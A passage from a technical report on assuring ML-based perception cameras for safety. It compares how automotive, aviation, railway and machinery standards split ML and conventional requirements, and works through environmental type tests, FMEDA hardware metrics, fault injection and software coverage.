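| Calibration drift | Both | The mounting can shift, and the model's boxes then give the wrong position | Vibration and ageing tests; position tests at the largest drift the camera would not report |
| Image-processing bug | Conventional | It is a systematic fault in ordinary code | Code review and comparison with reference pictures; new recognition tests after a correction |
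| Reduced numerical precision | ML | The chip works correctly, but it runs an altered model | Comparison of the original and altered models, with the altered one on the target chip |
| Bit flip in the model's weights | Conventional | It is a random hardware fault in memory | Estimated rate of flips; tests of error detection and correction |
| Late output | Both | The processor may be too slow, or the model may need too much computation | Timing tests on the hot target chip with crowded scenes |

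Some of these assignments are debatable. Possenti and colleagues place calibration faults mainly under ISO 26262, which suggests they belong to the conventional part. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm treat a calibration check as an AI safety requirement in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). Their example is a perception module that checks whether a vehicle is still inside its ODD. Every 10 minutes, the module must measure the camera's reprojection error, the distance between where a known point appears in the image and where the calibration predicts it will appear. If the error exceeds 2 pixels, the system must recalibrate or switch to other sensors.

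Whether 2 pixels is strict enough depends on the requirement. Suppose the pedestrian camera sits at a height h of 1.4 metres and judges a person's distance d from where their feet meet the road. If the camera tilts by a small angle δ, in radians, the error in distance is roughly

$$\Delta d \approx \frac{d^2\,\delta}{h}$$

If each pixel covers 0.03 degrees, a drift of 2 pixels shifts the estimated position of a person 20 metres away by about 30 cm, which is within the 50 cm that the camera's requirements allow. At 50 metres, the error is nearly 2 metres. The conventional part can show that the camera detects drift beyond some limit, but that limit has to be based on the accuracy the vehicle needs.

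Reduced precision and bit flips both change the numbers inside the model. Engineers often train a model with 32-bit numbers and then round them to 8 bits, which allow only 256 values, so that the model runs faster on the vehicle's chip. The rounding is deliberate and identical in every camera, so the engineers have in effect made a new model and must test it as one. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), includes an "analysis for differences" among its considerations for the hardware and software that will run the model.

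Engineers should compare the original and rounded models picture by picture, because two models with similar overall scores can miss different people. If the original model finds 9,120 of 10,000 pedestrians and the rounded one finds 9,118, the rounded model might miss 40 people the original found and find 38 it missed. That difference matters if, for example, most of the 40 are children.

A bit flip, by contrast, affects one camera at an unpredictable time, and memory with error correction can often repair it. If the engineers omit error correction because most flips barely affect the output, they have to measure how sensitive the model is to flips, and that measurement belongs in the ML part.

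An image-processing bug belongs to the conventional part, but fixing it can still affect the ML part, because the model may have learned from images the bug had altered.

Late output can also belong to either part. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) counts limited calculation performance as a performance insufficiency, whereas Possenti and colleagues list processing delays in radar as software faults. The pedestrian camera's output could be late because its software stalls or because a busy crossing produces hundreds of boxes to process.

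### What a QM rating leaves out

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on severity (S, 0 to 3), exposure (E, 1 to 4), which is how often the situation arises, and controllability (C, 0 to 3), which is how hard it is for people to avoid the harm. When none of these is zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. A total of 6 or less gives QM, for "quality management", and the standard then requires no special functional-safety measures.

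Abbaspour and colleagues argue that a component rated QM can cause a safety problem, contrary to a common belief. In their example, a feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

In the hazard analysis for ISO 26262, they rate this event S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and gives QM, so the hazard needs no special measures under that standard. They also note that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. They then analyse the same event under ISO 21448. Severity and controllability are still 2, but exposure plays no part in this initial screening. Because both ratings are above zero, the engineers have to assess the remaining risk.

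Abbaspour and colleagues assume for illustration that the remaining risk is too high, so the example doesn't establish that the feature is dangerous. Their rating of the event may also be too lenient, because a driver whose hands are off the wheel may struggle to react in time. Changing C2 to C3 would raise the total to 7, or ASIL A.

But a higher rating would not solve the main problem. ASIL A, or even ASIL D, would require more protection against malfunctions, such as better detection of processor faults. That would do little to help a model trained on too few roads resembling motorways, which would make the same mistake even if the processor worked perfectly.

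A pass in the conventional part can't count as a pass in the ML part, or the reverse. In the safety case, a QM rating can justify leaving out special measures against a component's malfunctions, but the writer still has to show that the model performs well enough. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend a full SOTIF assessment for every AI perception component, whatever its rating, and the use of ISO/PAS 8800 if the assessment finds hazards.

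### A rule for allocation

It is best to allocate requirements before anyone plans the tests. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a system that estimates a battery's charge, the first step is to define where ISO 26262 still applies and where ISO/PAS 8800 has to adapt it. For a perception sensor, the following four steps should settle most cases:

1. Rewrite the requirement until a single kind of test can show whether the camera meets it. "Works in rain" becomes a requirement to survive rain and a requirement to recognise people in it.
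2. Suppose the model meets its specification for every picture within the agreed limits. If the camera could still violate the requirement, put the requirement in the conventional part.
3. Suppose the lens, electronics and ordinary software all meet their specifications. If the camera could still violate the requirement, put it in the ML part.
4. Suppose the model and all the conventional components meet their specifications. If the camera could still violate the requirement, the specifications are incomplete and somebody has to extend them.

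For example, the requirement that the camera must recognise people when it is hot belongs in both parts. It goes in the conventional part because a good model could fail if the image chip produced more noise than the agreed limit, and in the ML part because a weak model could fail even when the noise was within that limit.

If a requirement goes in both parts, the interface contract should state a limit that both teams use, such as the noise limit here. Some conditions are hard to reduce to one number. With dirt, the shape and position of a patch may matter as much as its size, so both parts should rely on the same tests of the complete camera with a dirty lens.

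The fourth step catches the cracked and misted lens if the specifications allow a small crack and some condensation but don't cover the two together. It also catches simple omissions. If the model's specification covers only upright people, the camera can meet every specification and still miss someone lying in the road. ISO 21448 treats incomplete requirements as a separate kind of insufficiency.

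Engineers should repeat these steps whenever the design changes. If a supplier replaces the camera's conventional noise-reduction code with a small neural network, noise reduction now belongs in the ML part, and the old code review no longer provides evidence for it, even if the pictures look the same.

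## How standards for cars, aircraft, railways and machines draw the division

Suppliers can't allocate requirements between the ML and conventional parts entirely as they like, because their customers' standards already divide the two. The same kind of camera might detect pedestrians in front of a car, No Entry signs in front of a taxiing aircraft, people on the track ahead of a driverless train, or a hand near the blade of a circular saw. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have the most detailed guidance on trained models. Railways have almost none of their own, and machine builders have new laws but few technical standards to go with them.

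### Cars

The main document for AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, more quickly than a full standard. The first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 and is still current, although ISO lists it as due for revision. It applies to AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the "AI element", which can be the trained model alone or the larger AI system around it. It covers three sources of unsafe behaviour: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It therefore applies to both the ML part and the conventional part, but only for AI elements. The camera's power supply contains no AI, so ISO 26262 applies to it as usual.

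Within an AI element, the rules depend on the cause of the problem, as they do in Burton's and Hawkins's work. Engineers handle malfunctions with requirements adapted from ISO 26262, and output insufficiencies with an extended version of ISO 21448. ISO 26262 needs adapting partly because it calls for testing software unit by unit, and a neural network has no obvious units. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on how to identify them.

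It also has a chapter on how far engineers can trust the frameworks and tools they use to build a model, which the Adelard template had left as an open issue. It applies to some AI that ISO 21448 doesn't cover, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, because ISO 21448 is only for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers principles for building a safety argument for their own project, with an example structure in an annex. ISO explains in the introduction that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Hazard analysis is out of scope because it belongs to safety engineering for the whole vehicle. A supplier can use the specification to argue that its camera misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 pedestrians, but somebody at vehicle level has to determine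 whether that is good enough.

The same people have to join the results. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an argument built with ISO/PAS 8800 can become part of an overall safety case, which assessors then check against UL 4600. UL 4600 mainly covers whether an autonomous product's safety case is reasonably complete and well formed, and the case can draw on compliance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. This review is useful, but a well-formed case can still rest on a wrong assumption about the camera's images.

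### Aircraft

Aviation engineers divide an aircraft into systems, and systems into items of hardware or software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that trained models needed a level in between. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, calls this level the AI/ML constituent and defines it as a bounded collection of hardware or software items that supports one function of a subsystem. At least one item contains a model, and the others are "traditional" items that prepare the model's input or process its output.

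In Pai's aircraft camera, the constituent might include the code that scales each picture, the chip and software that run the model, and the code that counts detections over 12 frames. The lens and image chip would be in the same subsystem but outside the constituent. The constituent therefore contains a good deal of conventional hardware and software, so it is not the same as the ML part of a safety case. Within it, engineers need new rules in addition to the old ones.

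The old rules continue to apply to the traditional items:

- DO-178C covers software, from requirements to code and tests.
- DO-254 covers electronic hardware.
- DO-160 sets environmental tests for airborne equipment, such as heat and vibration.

For the model, EASA adds "learning assurance", the planned work that shows that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the constituent meets its requirements, copes with new data and withstands disturbances. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the software rules aren't enough. Those rules measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. In a neural network, every neuron plays some part in every answer, so one test case can give 100% coverage.

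#### From the trained model to the aircraft

Both the old and new rules apply when engineers move a trained model from powerful computers to the aircraft's own hardware. EASA expects them to identify every conversion of the model and check its effect. They then run the test data through the installed model and explain any difference in the results. After that, they test the constituent on its target hardware and again in its subsystem, including the sensors that feed it.

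According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot verify that the installed model matches the trained one by checking each item separately. Rounding the model's numbers could change which people it detects, and separate reviews of the code and the chip could still find no fault. Engineers therefore have to test for such changes after combining the items. This is the clearest example in the four sectors of a test aimed at the interface between the ML and conventional parts.

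The old rules don't cover all the conventional equipment either. EASA says that existing hardware guidance covers several kinds of chip but not graphics processors, which many engineers use to run neural networks. Tasks on these processors can interfere with each other in very complex ways, and the order of operations can vary. A supplier with a graphics processor in its camera therefore has to meet a conventional requirement without an established method for doing so. This counts against the Adelard view that traditional engineering can already handle everything except the ML.

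#### The joint industry standard

EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing a common standard for ML in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. Their committee slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), define the constituent much as EASA does but allow two forms. It can contain several items, or it can be part of one item, such as a model inside a larger program. In the second form, learning assurance covers part of a single piece of software and the old rules cover the rest.

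According to the slides, a deployed model is also software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a detector will miss some signs, and with the slides' own description of ML safety as a matter of performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors. "Correct" probably includes meeting an agreed error rate.

The other statement is that sensors, graphics processors and memory "are treated as random hardware". This makes sense for a memory chip that wears out. But a lens design that produces flare in low sun does so on every aircraft that carries it, so a random failure rate won't capture the problem. A supplier that took the slide literally could leave lens flare out of both branches of its safety case.

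So far, the regulators allow ML only where failures have limited consequences. The strictest development levels in aviation are A and B, and EASA initially won't accept constituents that contain items at either level. It also doesn't let engineers assign a lower level to an item within a constituent. The draft standard excludes levels A and B too, and covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

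The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft puts too much weight on the development process. It wants more evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA has already agreed a method of approval for one neural network, which Collins Aerospace built to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, so the existing rules can accommodate ML with some project-specific additions. That case was fairly easy, though, because the function is at the low-criticality level D and the pilot decides whether to take the advice.

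The company seeking approval must combine the results in its safety assessment of the system, and the regulator then decides whether to accept them. EASA considers that traditional methods can verify the constituent once it is part of the system.

#### Where things stood in December 2026

ED-324/ARP6983 was still unpublished at the start of December 2026. An early plan set publication for the end of 2024, and the 2025 slides gave a date of June 2026, after a first SAE ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The document's use cases, which would show engineers how to apply it, have a target date of June 2027.

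EASA's guidance is also changing. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and highly automated operations (EASA, 2026). EASA is developing formal rules separately, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. These are generic, but Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual aviation domains. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA was moving towards these domain-specific requirements by September 2026. A supplier starting now would have to work from Issue 02, the later drafts and whatever it agrees with EASA for its own project.

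### Railways

A driverless train needs a perception system to monitor the track in place of a driver. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, give three typical goals for such a system. It must recognise dangerous objects in the clearance envelope, the space the train needs to pass. It must recognise people in that space or close enough for the moving train's suction to endanger them. It must also avoid emergency braking without good reason.

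The railway software standard, EN 50716, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when or how to use it. Thomas and Conrad therefore propose dividing the requirements on the ML component into two kinds. Some are generic, such as how many pictures the component must process each second. Engineers can translate these into requirements on the computer and the code, then trace and check them with methods that comply with EN 50716. Most requirements, however, describe what the component must recognise, and engineers express those mainly through the data they use to train and test it.

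Of the four sectors' approaches, this is the closest to the Adelard division. Thomas and Conrad take up the idea of "micro operational design domains" to make the requirements more explicit than a data set can. Engineers would divide the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as straight single track at dusk in light rain, and give each set its own requirements and tests. They could then show that the training data cover every set and that the component works in each.

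Thomas and Conrad also suggest that explanation methods could identify which elements of a network help meet each of these requirements. This would restore some of the traceability of ordinary code, but the idea is more speculative than the tests. It also would not solve the coverage problem, because engineers have no generally accepted measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a network's structure.

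#### How good the train's perception must be

Before anyone can complete the ML argument, somebody has to set a target. European railway rules allow three ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and all three are difficult here:

- Engineers can follow an accepted code of practice, but no general one exists for safety-critical ML.
- They can compare the train with a similar system. Driverless metros run in protected surroundings, so they are not similar enough.
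- They can estimate the risk directly. One analysis of automated driving functions arrived at safety integrity levels from 1 to, in exceptional cases, 3 on the usual four-level scale.

safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains, settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand after considering further factors. That is 50 times the miss rate of 2 in 10,000 allowed for the pedestrian camera in this example.

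Train drivers might provide a benchmark, but researchers disagree about how well they perform. A simple assumption that drivers make one error in 1,000 hours leads to a demanding target. Another analysis found that drivers could avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Drivers may see an obstacle in time to brake but not in time to stop, so this figure doesn't show how often they see obstacles. A fair comparison would have to measure seeing separately from stopping. Until railways agree on a benchmark, the ML team can't say whether its model's measured performance is good enough.

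Thomas and Conrad expect that assuring the machine-learning component alone can achieve perhaps the lowest level of safety integrity. Any further assurance has to come from the surrounding design, for instance from conventional components that check the model. They would combine all of this in a safety case for the whole system, written during development so that it can influence the design. No railway standard yet gives a method for this, and they expect the rail sector to adapt approaches from cars and aviation.

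### Machines

Some circular saws and industrial vehicles already use AI to assist their operators. Wolny and colleagues consider cases where the AI becomes a safety function that people depend on to stop the machine. Two European laws then apply. The Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, covers the whole machine and its safety components. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI.

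Neither law divides the sensor into an ML part and a conventional part. Wolny and colleagues work through the example of an AI person detector that serves as a safety component:

1. If the model keeps learning in use, a notified body, meaning an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products, must check the detector. The AI Act then classes it as high-risk.
2. If the model stops learning before sale, that rule doesn't apply. But the Machinery Regulation also lists devices that detect people, and the detector may still need a notified body if no harmonised European standard exists for it. In that case, too, it is high-risk.
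3. If such a standard exists, the detector can fall into a lower-risk class with lighter duties.

The requirements for a detector can therefore change because a committee publishes a standard, even if the detector stays the same. High-risk systems need, among other things, risk management, control of the training data, record-keeping and evidence of accuracy and robustness. This describes the AI Act as of 2025. The EU Council gave final approval to changes in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so a manufacturer should check each step against the amended text.

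Machine builders use ISO 12100 to assess risks, and ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 for the functional safety of control systems. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds guidance on AI. It classifies a use of AI by the task it performs and by how well existing safety standards cover the technology. A small network whose every output engineers can check might belong in Class I, where the existing standards are enough, but a pedestrian detector almost certainly does not. The group that maintains IEC 61508 is leading work on the follow-up document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

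IEC TS 62998 specifically covers safety-related sensors that protect people, so it is an obvious document to consult for a person detector. Wolny and colleagues nevertheless leave it out of their selection of relevant standards, which suggests that the rules on sensors and AI are only loosely connected in this sector.

The manufacturer has to combine the results, sometimes with a notified body checking them, but usually doesn't write a safety case. Wolny and colleagues say safety cases are rare in machinery and note that ISO 13849, IEC 61508, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/IEC TS 22440 don't address them. They also object that no structured argument explains why a machine that meets the legal requirements is safe. They propose an open, worked example of a safety case that engineers and researchers could criticise together, but concede that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is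 weak.

### Where the line moves

| Sector | Unit | Rules for hardware and ordinary software | Rules for the trained model | Who joins the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | AI element | ISO 26262, adapted for AI elements | ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 21448 | Engineers responsible for the whole vehicle |
| Aircraft | ML constituent | DO-178C, DO-254 and DO-160 | EASA's learning assurance; ED-324/ARP6983 in draft | Company seeking approval |
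| Railways | ML component within a perception system | EN 50716 for software | No railway standard; Thomas and Conrad propose data and tests for each set of conditions | Writers of the overall safety case |
| Machines | Machine or safety component | ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 | AI Act duties if high-risk; guidance in ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Manufacturer, sometimes with a notified body |

All four sectors keep their established rules for hardware and ordinary software and add provisions for the ML model. They differ in how much of the sensor they group with the model. A machine builder's safety component can be the complete camera. An aircraft's ML constituent is smaller because it leaves out the lens, but it includes conventional code that railway engineers would handle under EN 50716.

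The choice of unit affects what engineers have to redo after a change. Suppose a supplier moves its camera's model to a newer processor. In aviation, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically, and the supplier must analyse which learning-assurance objectives the change affects. A supplier that treated the processor purely as conventional hardware might repeat only the heat test.

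None of the four sectors has a general limit on how noisy, late or distorted an image can be before the model's test results no longer apply. For aircraft, EASA comes closest. It expects tests of how the model responds to sensor noise, but leaves the company seeking approval to decide how much noise to test. For cars, ISO leaves such details to each project. The general rules for railways and machinery are not this detailed.

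It would be hard to write a single noise limit into a standard because the right limit depends on the model, so in all four sectors the companies involved have to agree on limits between themselves. Wolny and colleagues describe a related problem with AMLAS, a popular method for arguing that an ML component is safe. Critics found that it breaks "sufficient" safety down into claims such as "sufficient" data and a "sufficiently" correct model, even though how much is sufficient for one depends on the other.

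## Assuring the conventional part by type tests, hardware analysis and failure behaviour

Several standards in the four sectors set exact limits for heat, damp, vibration and electrical disturbance, though none sets a general limit on how noisy a picture may be. A supplier can have a test laboratory check a few sample cameras against these limits and get a clear result. Laboratory tests cover only some of the conventional part, so engineers also have to estimate how often the electronics will fail at random, show that the camera reacts properly when they do, and verify the ordinary software around the model.

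### A type test from start to finish

eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility* contains a complete type test, from the US federal rules for cameras that show drivers the area behind a car. The laboratory mounts the camera's outer parts on a fixture with the same seals as the car, so that only the surfaces that normally face the weather are exposed. It then runs three tests:

- In the corrosion test, the parts spend two periods of 24 hours in salt fog, with an hour's break in between.
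- In the humidity test, they go through 24 cycles of three hours: two hours at 38 °C and at least 90% humidity, then an hour at 0 °C in much drier air.
- In the temperature test, they go through four cycles of two hours: an hour at 80 °C, then an hour at 0 °C.

After each test, the engineers check the picture by placing seven cylinders, each 80 cm high and 30 cm wide, behind the car and photographing the driver's display. The display must show five of the cylinders completely and a strip at least 15 cm wide of each of the other two. The three farthest cylinders, about 6 metres behind the bumper, must have an average width of at least 5 minutes of arc (a twelfth of a degree) as seen by the driver. The laboratory's report should identify the units tested and record the conditions, measurements and result.

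These limits are too narrow for the pedestrian camera, which has to work from −40 to 85 °C and sits on a vibrating car. Its supplier would more likely use the ISO 16750 series. The draft of the series' first part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Environmental conditions and testing for electrical and electronic equipment* (2023), distinguishes electrical, mechanical, thermal, climatic and chemical loads, and gives each severity level a code letter. The right letter depends largely on where the equipment is mounted. A device on the car's body mostly has to withstand random vibration, while one in a door also has to survive years of slamming. If no level fits, the customer and supplier can agree on a different one under the letter Z.

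The other tests follow the same pattern:

- **Vibration.** The laboratory bolts the camera to a shaking table. Basler, a maker of industrial cameras, gives its limits in Basler's *Stress Test Results*. The table sweeps from 10 to 500 Hz along each axis, at up to 20 times the acceleration of gravity, and then delivers 100 shocks in each direction.
- **Water.** The laboratory might hold the camera under a metre of water for half an hour, then open the housing and look for moisture.
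- **Supply voltage.** An engineer drops the supply from 12 volts to perhaps 6 for a fraction of a second, as starting an engine can do, and records the pictures meanwhile.
- **Electromagnetic interference.** The vehicle or component stands in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves, while an antenna exposes it to a strong field. For whole vehicles, the frequencies run from 20 to 2,000 MHz, according to Interference Technology, a trade publication. The engineers watch for malfunctions such as false warnings.

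ISO 16750 also defines five classes of outcome. In class A, the device works as designed during and after the test. In class B, it keeps working but may drift out of tolerance during the test. A class C device stops and recovers by itself, a class D device needs a reset, and a class E device needs repair. A camera that goes black for two seconds when the engine starts and then recovers is in class C, so it fails if the requirement is to keep running through the voltage dip.

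### From a few samples to every camera

The safety case must support a claim about every camera on the road, but the laboratory has tested perhaps ten. The argument is that these ten withstood the loads, so every camera of the same design will. The side claim supporting this inference has three premises: the cameras on sale have the same design as the samples, the factory keeps differences between units small, and engineers know how each load causes damage.

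Carmakers support the first two premises partly by testing twice. According to the equipment supplier ATEC, engineers following General Motors' standard GMW3172 first test units built to the intended production design, then later test units made with the actual production tooling. For chips, the qualification standard is AEC-Q100. Several of its stress tests require parts from three production lots, according to a NASA presentation, so they can reveal differences between batches.

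The third premise matters because a test lasts weeks and a car lasts many years. Engineers use harsher conditions to make up the difference. For many chemical kinds of ageing, heat speeds up the damage by a factor of

$$\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{use}} - \frac{1}{T_{test}}\right)\right]$$

T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E_a is the activation energy, which depends on the ageing mechanism. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 85 °C does as much damage as 26,000 hours at 40 °C, but with 0.4 electronvolts it does only as much as about 6,400 hours. The same test could therefore represent the camera's whole life or only part of it, and the laboratory report would look the same in both cases.

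According to the text on GlobalSpec, the chip qualification standard JESD47L advises against using its tests indiscriminately and tells engineers to check each project for new failure mechanisms. The German industry association ZVEI (2015) describes how to choose between the standard stress tests, longer versions of them, and "robustness validation", which examines how much margin a part has under its actual conditions of use.

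Statistics alone would not justify the step from samples to all units. ASTM (2021) defines reliability R as the probability that a product will function for a specified time under specified conditions. If n sample units all pass, the confidence C that the reliability is at least R is

$$C = 1 - R^n$$

Ten passes give 90% confidence only that at least 79% of cameras would pass. Showing that at least 95% would pass, at the same confidence, takes 45 passes, which matches the sample size in another NASA presentation. Showing that no more than 1 camera in 10,000 would fail takes about 23,000 passes. Type tests on ten samples are persuasive because of what engineers know about the design, the factory and the physics.

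This is also why the method does not work for recognition. Heat damage generally increases with temperature, so a camera that survives 85 °C will almost certainly survive 60 °C, and engineers can test the extremes instead of everything in between. Pictures cannot be ordered this way, and a model that finds a pedestrian in rain at dusk may still miss one in a patterned coat at noon. There is no known mechanism from which engineers could work out which coats to test, so they have to sample the conditions of the ODD.

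### Random failures and the hardware metrics

A camera that passes every type test can still fail at random. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find out how. For each part, they write down how it could fail, what would happen, and what would reveal it. As Possenti and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a stuck memory cell, can cause an error, such as a wrong value in the picture. The error can in turn cause a failure, when the camera stops doing what its designers intended.

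A more detailed version, FMEDA, adds failure rates and diagnostics. Failure rates are given in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. The table shows a simplified analysis of the pedestrian camera with invented rates.

| Fault | Rate (FIT) | Effect | What detects it | Undetected (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply fails | 120 | No picture | Timer for missing pictures | 0.12 |
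| Memory resends an old picture | 80 | Frozen picture | Picture counter | 0.80 |
| Part of the image chip fails | 60 | Wide stripes | Test pattern in each picture | 1.20 |
| Processor miscalculates | 40 | Wrong boxes | Second processor repeats the work | 0.88 |
| All other faults | 200 | No danger on their own | Various | – |

The total is 500 failures per billion hours, of which 300, or 60%, are dangerous. The diagnostics detect 297 of these, so the diagnostic coverage is 99%, and 3 dangerous failures per billion hours remain undetected:

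$$500 \times 0.6 \times (1 - 0.99) = 3$$

A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have about one such failure a year between them.

ISO 26262 assesses these results with three measures. The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that remains after excluding undetected faults that are dangerous on their own. Here it is 1 − 3/500, or 99.4%. The latent fault metric covers hidden faults that are dangerous only in combination with another fault. Suppose 40 of the 200 "other" failures disable a diagnostic unnoticed. The camera still works, but the next dangerous fault will go undetected. Leaving out the 3 failures already counted, the metric is 1 − 40/497, or about 92%. The third measure is the overall rate of random failures that violate a safety goal, including these combinations.

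| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Rate of random hardware failures | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

For ASIL B, these targets are recommendations. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles that combine perception at ASIL B with braking and steering at ASIL D. The camera here would meet both ratio targets even for ASIL D. Its 3 FIT is also below the limit of 10 FIT, but that limit covers everything that could violate the same safety goal, which leaves 7 FIT for the controller and the brakes together.

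The rates are less certain than their decimal places imply. The camera maker Teledyne Vision Solutions explains in *Mean Time Between Failures (MTBF)* that it calculates them from a standard model and data on each component. The calculation assumes equipment fixed on the ground and accounts for the surrounding temperature but not the temperature inside the camera, so a supplier could not simply reuse the figure for a moving car. The figure also covers only the useful-life period, before parts wear out. A rate of 500 FIT corresponds to a mean time between failures of 2 million hours, or 228 years, which is longer than any camera will last.

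A good failure rate per hour does not guarantee a good result per pedestrian either. The earlier example allowed hardware to cause 0.1 misses in 10,000 encounters, or 1 in 100,000. Suppose an undetected failure stays in the camera until the owner scraps the car after 8,000 hours of driving. Averaged over that life, the probability that the camera has already failed when a pedestrian appears is roughly

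$$3 \times 10^{-9} \times \frac{8{,}000}{2} = 1.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

This slightly exceeds the allowance, even though the camera meets the strictest hardware targets. Finding such failures in a workshop check every 400 hours would reduce the probability to about 1 in 1.7 million.

### What the camera must do when it fails

Detecting a failure prevents harm only if the vehicle responds in time. The requirement therefore has to state which failures the camera must detect, what it must signal, and how soon the vehicle must reach a safe state. ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the point at which a hazardous event could occur without intervention.

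In its safe state, the camera has to send an explicit message that its data are invalid. Sending an empty list of pedestrians is not safe, because the controller would receive the same list from a working camera on an empty road. After the message, the vehicle has to reach its own safe state, perhaps by handing over to the driver or by slowing down and relying on another sensor.

The camera's requirements allow 100 milliseconds for the warning, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. At 30 pictures a second, detecting two missing pictures takes 67 milliseconds. If the message takes another 10, the camera meets the limit. Engineers might prefer to wait for five missing pictures so that a brief glitch doesn't trigger a false alarm, but the warning would then take 177 milliseconds. They would have to find a faster check or show that the vehicle can tolerate the delay.

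Engineers test all this by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. On a bench, they point the camera at a known scene and connect it to a real or simulated braking controller. They then cause a fault listed in the FMEA, for example by cutting the power, shorting a data line or overwriting a memory cell. They record how long the camera takes to send the warning and whether the controller responds correctly.

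The frozen picture shows why a paper analysis is not enough. The controller checks that each picture's number is one higher than the last. If the image chip writes the number, it freezes with the picture and the controller detects the fault. If the sending code writes it, the number keeps rising and the controller misses the fault. An FMEA could credit the counter with 99% coverage in both designs, but a bench test would quickly reveal the flaw in the second.

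The formula for sample cameras also applies to injected faults. If the engineers inject 230 faults and the camera detects all of them, they can be 90% confident that its coverage is at least 99%. This holds only if they choose the faults at random, in proportion to how often each occurs. A set of 230 faults chosen because they are easy to inject, such as pulled plugs, is much weaker evidence.

Modern chips have so many possible faults that Andreasyan and colleagues call injecting every one prohibitively expensive. They suggest reinforcement learning as a research direction, in which a program learns from earlier results which fault to inject next, but they have not tested it.

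Software can imitate some faults more easily. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues, for example, offers four severity levels for each fault and labels every affected picture. Imitated faults test the software that receives the pictures, but not whether the camera's own circuits detect a fault. A test on the target hardware with simulated surroundings comes closer to checking this. Bloomfield and colleagues note that such tests are repeatable and make faults easier to locate, although the simulated input may be unrealistic.

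### Verifying the software around the model

Most of the code in the camera is ordinary, so engineers can review it, test it and trace each requirement to it. They also run static analysis, which can find errors such as reading beyond the end of a list.

Coverage measures show what the tests have missed. Suppose the post-processing keeps a box if its score is at least 0.7 and it lies outside the strip of the image that shows the car's bonnet. Two tests can exercise both outcomes, one with a strong detection outside the strip, which the code keeps, and one with a weak detection outside it, which the code drops. Neither shows that the bonnet check works. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition alone can change the result, so the engineers must add a strong detection inside the strip. ISO 26262 highly recommends this measure at ASIL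 D.

Coverage won't reveal a bad requirement. The earlier bug, where the code discards every box touching the edge of the picture, could come from a requirement to "discard incomplete boxes". The code would then pass all its tests and still miss people stepping in from the side. Somebody has to check the code against the detailed requirements, and also check those requirements against the purpose of the camera.

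If the ordinary code shares a processor with the model, a fault in the software that runs the model could overwrite the list of boxes or use up the time the post-processing needs. Engineers therefore reserve memory and processor time for each and test that neither can use the other's. They also have to trust the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the chip. Andreasyan and colleagues point out that verification takes substantially more work without a qualified compiler, and that some of the evidence may have to be produced again after every software update.

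### How routine this work is

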